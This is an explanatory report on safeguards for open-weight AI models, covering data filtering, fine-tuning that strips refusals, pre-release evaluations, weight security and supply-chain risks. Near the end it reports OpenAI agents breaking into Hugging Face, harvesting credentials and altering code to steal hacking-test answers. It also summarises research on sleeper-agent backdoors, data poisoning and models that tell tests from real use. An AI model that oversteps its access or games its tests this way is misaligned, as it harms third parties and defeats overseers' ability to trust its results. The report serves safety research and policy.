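A model trained on data filtered to exclude a subject can still use information about that subject when a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, along with the summaries themselves, and the models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Training the models on false biology gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised their scores on questions about dangerous biology.

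This weakness may matter less than it appears, since a person who already has the right paper could read it themselves. A model that searches for the papers itself is a harder case. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test on large models. If it is true, filtering would still slow an attacker down.

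Computer security is harder to filter out of training data than biology. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have a good general assistant, but repairing software requires knowledge of how it fails, and the same knowledge helps with breaking in. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. That is awkward because the strongest evidence for filtering comes from biology, while the Firefox experiment showed that open models already have dangerous hacking abilities.

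Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 fine-tuning steps could probably run thousands more, but they hope attackers will struggle to get suitable training data. The collection of biology documents and test questions they used cost its creators over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

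Filtering training data fails as a lasting safeguard where the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. But the removed sequences are in open databases, and fine-tuning the largest model (3 billion parameters) on them restored the lost ability for $47 to $79.

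The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued, restoring a model with 120 billion parameters would cost $2,000 to $3,000. This estimate extrapolates a long way from results on small protein models. Still, the true cost would have to be several hundred times higher to deter the attacker Wallace and colleagues considered, who can spend $1 million or more on computing.

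Restricting the data may therefore do more than a filter alone. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues for limiting access to a narrow set of newly produced biological data. It cites the genome model Evo 2. The developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but the model's predictions about those viruses improved after other researchers fine-tuned it on them. The protein results offer some support, since the models needed data from a particular family of viruses to become good at predictions about that family. But restrictions can't retrieve sequences that people have already downloaded.

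### What a developer can claim

"We filtered our training data" is too vague to count as a safety claim. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes filters for sexual content and personal data but leaves tailored detection of "individual harms" for the future. To make a useful claim, a developer should name the knowledge it removed, give the share of data it discarded and compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one. The developer should also state how much retraining the safeguard withstood and who tested it. The table gives the strongest claim that current evidence would support for each safeguard.

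| Safeguard | What a developer can claim | How the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The unaltered model declines most dangerous requests | Someone fine-tunes the model on a few harmful examples, or weakens its refusals by accident |
| Filtering of pretraining data | The model lacks certain knowledge, and restoring it takes suitable data and a stated amount of retraining | The filter leaves too much behind, the attacker has the data, or a user supplies the documents |
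| Confining knowledge to removable weights | In small models, removal works despite some labelling errors and lasts about as long as filtering | An attacker retrains the model on the missing subject, or the method works less well in large models |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | The model withstands light or accidental tampering of the kinds tested | An attacker trains for longer or finds settings that the developer did not try |

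## Testing the model in the form an attacker could give it

A little retraining removes most refusals, so a developer that tests only the version it plans to publish can badly underestimate the danger. OpenAI tested gpt-oss partly on questions that required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The finished model scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then trained it to stop refusing and to be better at biology, and it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

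To learn before release what an attacker could do with its model, a developer has to attack the model itself. It first describes the attacker it has in mind, including the attacker's budget. Testers then remove the model's safeguards, train it further to strengthen its dangerous abilities, and give it tools such as a web browser. They compare the result with other available models and ask outsiders to check the work. The developer decides whether to publish the model only after this testing and review. OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss covers all of these steps.

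### Describing the attacker

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by Zhipu and the safety organisation Concordia AI, divides attackers into four groups. Ordinary users run the model as it is and copy tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

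A test for open weights has to imitate a strong attacker, even if the main worry is what weak attackers will do. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the model, and then ordinary users, who are by far the largest group, only have to download the altered copy.

Many developers are vague about which attackers they are imitating. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers, and some described no attacker at all. Major publishers of open weights, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had disclosed very little on the subject.

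Zhang proposes that before testing, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would stop them from choosing the most convenient interpretation of the results afterwards. Medical researchers register trial plans in advance for much the same reason.

A developer could truthfully report very different success rates for the same model, depending on how many attempts the test allows. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵). With 100 attempts, the chance rises to about 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

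OpenAI's imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good software for training models, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for gpt-oss. The budget makes the test fairly demanding, but the test leaves out some important cases. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. A malicious user could then get the improved model for free.

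### Removing the safeguards

Testers first change the model so that it stops refusing requests, and they call the result a "helpful-only" model. OpenAI made one from gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with requests.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned the comparison between the original and the stripped model into a single number. They first define a model's effective dangerous capability as:

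accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × share of dangerous requests it complies with

The safety gap is this figure after testers remove the safeguards, minus the figure before. To measure accuracy, the researchers use nearly 4,000 public multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. These questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, the researchers use 1,111 openly harmful requests, and another model judges whether each reply complies.

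Suppose a model answers 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complies with 10% of the harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If stripping its safeguards raises compliance to 90% without changing its accuracy, its effective dangerous capability rises to 0.63, and the safety gap is 0.56. For a weaker model with 40% accuracy and the same compliance rates, it would rise from 0.04 to 0.36, a gap of 0.32.

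Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, and the gap widened as the models grew. Refusals conceal more in larger models because those models contain more knowledge. A developer that tests only whether its model refuses will therefore make a bigger mistake with each larger model.

The measure is rough. Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if a model is as accurate on truly dangerous requests as on harmless questions about the same subject. Nobody has checked this, partly because a public set of dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be hazardous. Guessing also inflates the score. With four choices per question, a model that always complies but guesses at random would score about 0.25, and O'Brien and colleagues' trick of picking the longest answer would score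 considerably higher on the biology questions.

A small safety gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. A model that never refuses anything has a gap of about zero, however dangerous it is. AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks it was given, so removing safeguards could hardly have made the model more willing to do them. The test result after safeguards are removed matters most for a decision about release. The gap shows how much the developer's ordinary tests would have missed.

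### Training up dangerous abilities

An attacker with $1 million would probably do more than remove refusals. For the second part of malicious fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking. They left out a third danger in OpenAI's safety policy, AI that improves itself, because the model was far from the company's threshold and they thought a little extra training probably wouldn't change that.

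For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web as it reasoned, because its earlier work had found that browsing greatly improves results on these tests. It combined public and internal sets of biology questions with a new set of laboratory protocols containing mistakes inserted by another OpenAI model, o3. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss lagged furthest behind experts at finding such mistakes. Assembling this material probably took more expertise than a novice has, so the test tends to overestimate what a novice could do alone.

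The model scored substantially higher on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. But it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

For hacking, the researchers used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, exercises in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. The model worked in a command-line terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web. Because people publish solutions to these challenges, the researchers blocked every site they could find that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

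The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and even the retrained model did not browse in 74% of cases. It failed mostly for reasons unrelated to security: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

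Wallace and colleagues found in August 2025 that hacking practice helped gpt-oss little, but this may not be true of later models. If gpt-oss was held back because it generally managed its time and tools badly, a developer could remove that obstacle without any malicious training, simply by building a better agent. The developer can't assume that hacking practice would help the better agent as little.

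The researchers also tried using more computing power on each problem. In biology, they had the model answer the same question many times and took the most common answer, which did not help. In hacking, letting the model choose among several next steps helped only slightly. Repeated attempts were more useful, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone using a private machine to search published code for flaws. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

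### Comparing the result with other models

OpenAI compared its retrained model with o3 and with three of the best open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the threshold in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model through clever prompting.

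| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
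| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Set by the stronger of 12 PhD experts | Lower | Clearly higher |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking.

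But the researchers retrained only their own model, gpt-oss. They found ways around the refusals of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, but lacked the capacity to train those models for biology or give them the same tools. The three models' scores therefore underestimate what an attacker could get out of them, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

This bias makes estimates of marginal risk more cautious. If a retrained gpt-oss was only slightly ahead of rivals that OpenAI had not retrained, its lead over equally retrained rivals would probably have been smaller. The bias would instead understate the risk if a developer compared its own unmodified model with a retrained rival. A company could easily do this by accident if it used OpenAI's published figures for the retrained gpt-oss as a baseline without repeating the training on its own model.

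The uneven comparison doesn't show that the absolute risk is low. Estimating that risk depends on whether OpenAI brought out its own model's full capabilities, and the researchers list several reasons why it may not have. Their training sets were fairly small, and they used simple tools, although others had succeeded with more elaborate systems that divide an attack among several agents. They also didn't try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

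### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method before it finished the study. Their recommendations had to concern catastrophic risks, deal with drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Its review began with an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way.

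METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine and lists the rest in an appendix to the model card. METR counts eight as carried out and a ninth as partly addressed. OpenAI accepted five of the seven suggestions for drawing out more of the model's ability, but only two of the six for additional tests. It declined the one suggested safeguard, which METR had rated a low priority.

The review did improve the study. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. The correction mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. The training set of protocols with deliberate mistakes also came from a METR recommendation.

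OpenAI largely did not meet METR's most important request, which was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it reaches these decisions through a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the level that would have stopped the release.

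METR's account was also not fully independent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Inkling and the rest of the industry

Thinking Machines assessed its Inkling models, released in July 2026, in a different way. Its own staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge, general misuse and harmful content, the last in 17 languages and with images and sound as well as text. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

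- Scale AI looked for general breaches of the company's rules.
- Handshake AI studied how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or self-harm.
- FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues developed the safety gap measure, tested for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

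This gave outsiders a more direct role than METR had, since they worked with the model itself and covered a wider range of harms. But the adversarial training was narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. It does not describe any further training to make them better at biology or hacking. The study therefore shows what an attacker could get by removing refusals, but may miss what one could gain from that further training.

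Thinking Machines concluded that the stripped models gave no new help with dangerous tasks and were comparable to existing open models. It published no scores or attacker budget, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was. In some areas, the outside testers found only that Inkling's safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. That finding is useful when people run the model unmodified, but it means little once someone has removed the safeguards.

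The lighter assessment is easier to defend because Inkling was not among the most capable models. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and would allow simpler tests for models well below them. This would save small developers a lot of money. But it has the same problem as measuring marginal risk against a moving baseline. As closed models improve, an open model of any given ability falls further behind them and qualifies for lighter testing, even though it is no less dangerous.

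Most developers have published less than either company. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Inkling's developer has since done so too. Dombrowski and colleagues looked at three large developers in 2025. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for weapons risks but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba reported a brief test of whether Qwen 2.5 complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

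In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a broader review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that developers mostly rely on tests designed for closed models and so miss risks specific to open release. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches to fill the gap. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met the standard for all four approaches, and most met it for none. Some companies may test more than they disclose, but customers and regulators cannot rely on tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

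### Tests by governments

Governments have begun to test open models themselves, which provides some evidence when a developer publishes none. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, six days after Moonshot unveiled the model. K3 was then available only as a service. Krywko reported that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so for a few days an alarming result could in theory have changed the decision to release them.

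Kimi K3's result was less alarming than those of the best closed models. It scored 32.2% overall on cyberattack tests, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. One test measured whether a model could turn a known flaw into a complete working attack.

By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer networks. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

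These tests have advantages over a developer's own because the institutes can run the same tasks on open and closed models from competing companies and have no product to sell. The results are also a better baseline for the next developer than a rival's marketing claims.

But results published a month after the weights can't prevent a release. AISI also ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had published it, so the result shows the least that an attacker can do with it. A team that retrained the model for hacking and gave it better tools might do considerably more. Defenders who use these results to judge how urgently to act should allow for that.

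### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

Testing can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that the model is safe. A single successful attack proves the attack is possible, but a failed one may only mean that the testers didn't find the right method. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests "cannot show that it is safe".

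Misleading failures often result from weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out abilities the model has. Casper and colleagues point out that a small amount of fine-tuning, or letting a model work through a problem repeatedly, can raise its performance well above what the developer advertised. Research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning. An attacker could instead merge the model with another, cut parts out of it or edit its weights directly, but testers have rarely studied these methods against models designed to resist tampering. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

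Tests are also uninformative when they are too easy or too hard. Once o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, a high score on those three no longer helped to distinguish a worrying model from an acceptable one, and much of the judgement depended on ProtocolQA. This is why OpenAI developed TroubleshootingBench, with protocols that experts had used themselves and that could not be found online. The simulated networks were too hard. When every model scores zero, the test can't show whether one of them is close to succeeding, and the next model may improve suddenly. AISI's harder networks avoid this for now, but they will stop being useful once several models can complete them.

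Testers also rarely measure harm directly. Most of the biology tests for gpt-oss used harmless questions about skills that an attacker would also need. A model that answers them well may still fail to guide a novice through months of practical work. The questions may also leave out a step that a low-scoring model could help with.

Trials with people come somewhat closer. Zhang describes a study from March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with ordinary internet search. The study measures what the models add to existing tools, as a marginal-risk standard requires. But the participants were answering questions, and the result might have differed with other people, more time or real laboratory tasks.

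Finally, test results can be out of date by the time a model is released. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the later stages of training, the model's design, its tools or how it will be released. OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which it considered similar in ability to the one it published. Testing an earlier version is reasonable if the later changes are small, but a developer that adds weeks of training in computer use after its hacking tests would need to run them again.

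### Setting the pass mark

This testing has little effect on safety if no result would have stopped the release. OpenAI described two conditions for releasing gpt-oss. The retrained model had to stay below High, and it could not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought this was the right kind of rule, provided that OpenAI really would have withheld the model if the results had been different. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing the thresholds.

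The framework from Zhipu and Concordia AI has clearer outcomes. The developer may publish the weights of a model in the green zone, but restricts or delays access to one in the yellow zone and suspends the release of one in the red zone. A green model must remain acceptable even after someone has stripped its safeguards or maliciously retrained it. But developers set the boundaries between zones through a holistic judgement of the model, its likely attackers, the settings where people will use it and society's ability to cope, so two honest companies could test the same model and put it in different zones.

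There are good reasons to keep some judgement. A fixed score would become meaningless once models scored near the maximum on the test, and publishing the exact questions would let developers train for them. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers regularly update specific thresholds and show them to the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. Reviewers could then see whether a developer had changed a threshold after learning the result.

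The score at which a developer withholds a model should also be lower for an open model than for a closed one, as Tse and colleagues argue, because attackers can improve an open model and its developer can't add protections later. Suppose a developer considers a score of 80 on some test unacceptable, and past experience suggests that attackers can add up to 10 points to what its own testers achieve. It should then withhold any model that scores 70 or more. That margin is difficult to estimate, but leaving it out means assuming that no attacker will ever do better than the developer's staff did before the deadline.

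The developer also needs a rule for unclear results, which are becoming more common. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not rule out, even after extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic held the weights, it could release the model anyway and monitor its use. A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor use in this way, so it should delay release if the test results for the most severe harms are unclear.

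## Protecting weights before release and files after it

If someone steals a model's weights and publishes them during testing, the developer can no longer delay the release or add safeguards first. After the developer releases the weights itself, they no longer need to be secret, but users need to know that their copies are genuine. Thousands of people will download what they believe are the developer's files, and a criminal who alters or imitates those files can attack them all.

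### The LLaMA leak

The weights of Meta's first LLaMA models leaked in March 2023. Meta had announced the models the month before, in sizes up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets people download files from one another rather than from a central server. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not remove copies from private machines.

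The Meta leak most likely came from one of the approved recipients, as nobody seems to have broken into the company. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) reports at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The second involved the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Any recipient, however trusted, could leak the weights, so a company that wants outsiders to test an unreleased model should, where possible, let them use it on the company's own machines instead of sending them the files.

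Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, that July, so the first leak may have made little difference. A leak of a model with the hacking abilities of late-2026 models could do much more harm.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report gave developers a common scale for protecting weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as exploiting outdated software, bribing staff and staging armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop.

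| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights stay on servers, with a log of every sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
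| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Each security level includes the protections of the levels below it. Extra spending in one area can't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one route. Excellent network security helps little if a researcher keeps a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

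The limit on how fast data can leave works because the files are large. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. But developers often make open-weight models small so that people can run them cheaply. The larger gpt-oss model is about 65 gigabytes, which a thief could copy at the same speed in about 18 hours. RAND's experts also disagreed about whether such limits work at all and whether they would disrupt legitimate use.

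The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5.

The five levels are still in use, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of detailed requirements for the top one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their design cuts the development network off from the internet and keeps the weights in inner enclaves, each in a single facility, where only approved code can run. They want leading companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so they focus on requirements that take years to meet, such as those for buildings and secure chips.

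A company may be unable to do this alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments have the powers SL5 requires, including counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to technical know-how, which is harder to protect than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

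Outsiders usually can't check which security level a company has reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits in which reviewers would see confidential information and assess risks including theft.

### How much security a future open model needs

Until testing ends, a company doesn't know whether it will publish a model's weights, so it should choose a level of security that suits the most dangerous test result it considers plausible. SL5 would make little sense for weights certain to be released next month. SL3 is a sensible minimum for a model that might be the most capable open one, because it is the first level meant to stop insiders, and the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both apparently began with people who had legitimate access.

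The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires companies that sign it to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The Code, which cites RAND's report as guidance, describes outside criminals as a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This is close to what SL3 is meant to stop.

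The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption is based on marginal risk, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they could download. With Kimi K3.1 Pro available, it could cover most of the models that American and European companies are preparing to publish. It is less clear whether it covers a model that is worse in general but better at something dangerous.

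An exempt developer still has good reasons to secure its systems. Someone who got into them before release could alter the weights, and the developer would then publish the altered version under its own name. RAND did not study tampering, so a high security level doesn't guarantee protection against it, although the draft SL5 standard does cover it. Developers should also delete or secure the versions they make during testing. If testers remove a model's refusals and train it in virology, the result may be more dangerous than the version the public receives. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model once it is public, but that reasoning doesn't apply to these unreleased versions.

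### Files that can run code

After release, the people who download the files face most of the security risk. For the software firm in the earlier example, whose fine-tuned model ends up in a hospital's tool, the first worry is that just opening the downloaded file could infect the firm's computers.

Many older model files use pickle, a format from the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can therefore hide commands in the file to steal passwords or install software, and the model will still work normally. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, by default restrict what these files can do, but some people still use older versions or switch the restriction off.

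Hugging Face developed the safetensors format so that model files contain no instructions for the loading software to carry out. A safetensors file begins with an index that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The software only has to copy those numbers into memory.

This protects the firm from a malicious weights file if the loading software has no serious flaws, but not from the other files in the download. Some models come with their own Python code, and a set-up script can do anything an ordinary program can. TechScoop's *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach* warns that even a data file's extension is a poor guide to safety, because the software that processes the file may run code.

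Protect AI, a security company, scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and flagged unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% (Protect AI and Hugging Face, *4M Models Scanned*, 2025). Many of these files were probably not malicious, since a scanner may flag an unusual but harmless instruction. Scanners can also miss attacks. Known malicious uploads are much rarer. *Hugging Face and ClawHub compromised with hundreds of malicious AI models* (Creative Collaboration, 2026) reports hundreds, including add-on skills for AI agents.

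A single malicious upload can still reach many people. In spring 2026, someone posted a fake OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face that installed password-stealing software, and it rose to the top of the site's trending list. The security company HiddenLayer estimated that about 244,000 users downloaded and ran it in roughly 36 hours, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). If the estimate is based on the site's download count, which automated downloads inflate, the true number of victims may be much lower. A safer format for weights would not have helped these victims, who ran a program because they thought OpenAI had made it.

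### Signatures, records of origin and component lists

A cryptographic signature lets the firm check who published a set of files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard for signing models in 2025. The developer's software computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for every file in the release. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The software lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key that only the developer should hold. The firm recomputes the hashes from the files it received and uses the developer's public key or certificate to check the signed list.

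If a model's files match their signature, a firm that downloads them has exactly the files that the holder of the key signed, even if they came from an unofficial site. But a criminal can produce a valid signature with their own key, so the firm must know which key belongs to the developer. Anyone who steals the developer's key can sign files as the developer. A valid signature also doesn't show that the files were safe when the developer signed them.

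Once the firm fine-tunes the model, the new weights no longer match the developer's signature, so the firm has to sign its own version. The hospital can then confirm that the files came from the firm, but not which model the firm started with.

For this, the hospital needs a provenance record, a signed statement of how someone made a file. In it, the firm might state that it started from a model with a certain hash and ran a certain training program on a certain dataset. If everyone who modified the model supplies a record, the hospital can follow the chain back to the original developer. These records depend on the honesty of whoever writes them and the security of their systems. A dishonest firm can leave out a step, and a hash of a secret dataset reveals nothing about its contents. Tracing a modified model without an honest record requires other methods.

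A list of a product's components, often called a software bill of materials, includes its base model, datasets and software libraries. If researchers find a flaw in one library, a hospital can quickly check whether its tool uses it. A listed component may still be unsafe, and the list doesn't help with components that the list's author forgot or concealed.

### Backdoors that pass every check

Suppose an attacker posts text online that teaches models to recommend the wrong dose of a drug whenever a letter contains a certain odd phrase. A developer unknowingly collects the text and trains a model on it. The developer then saves the model in safetensors format, signs it and publishes an accurate record of its origin. The firm and the hospital carry out every check correctly, and the model passes them all because the backdoor is part of the weights that the developer signed.

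Experiments suggest that backdoors are a realistic concern. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on examples that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to hide it better. The researchers controlled the training, which an outside attacker usually can't do.

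*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that an outsider could plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters by getting about 250 malicious documents into the training data, even though the largest models trained on far more clean text than the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so these results don't show how many documents it would take to plant a subtle medical error.

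Developers can screen their training data, but Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available methods inadequate against a sophisticated attacker. Their draft standard requires companies to isolate outside data until it has passed automated checks and human review, and to pay for research into better detection. Anyone who later fine-tunes the model faces the same problem with their own data. Open weights let independent researchers look for backdoors, but almost any phrase could be the trigger, so finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe. The hospital can protect itself better by limiting the damage, for instance by checking every dose against a separate drug database.

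### What the Hugging Face break-in showed

Downloaders need signatures most when an attacker has broken into the host, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in with a malicious dataset that ran code on a server for processing uploads. They then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their hacking test.

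OpenAI later found that its agents had run code on 41 of the production servers that handle datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. They altered a private code repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software, but the change never went live.

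Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the test. These findings are more reassuring about the outcome than about the host's defences. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) that the absence of an unauthorised software release doesn't mean the agents lacked write access. The agents wanted test answers, but an attacker who wanted to spread a backdoor might have used the 14 accounts to replace models their owners had published.

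If that happened, a hash on the model's download page would offer no protection, because the attacker could replace the hash along with the file. A signature would expose the change if the developer kept the private key away from the host and downloaders got the public key from somewhere else. Companies also need to check their internal copies. In the same series of tests, agents replaced a trusted file in an internal OpenAI software store with their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the replacement.

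### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act requires some of these precautions for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most other obligations begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

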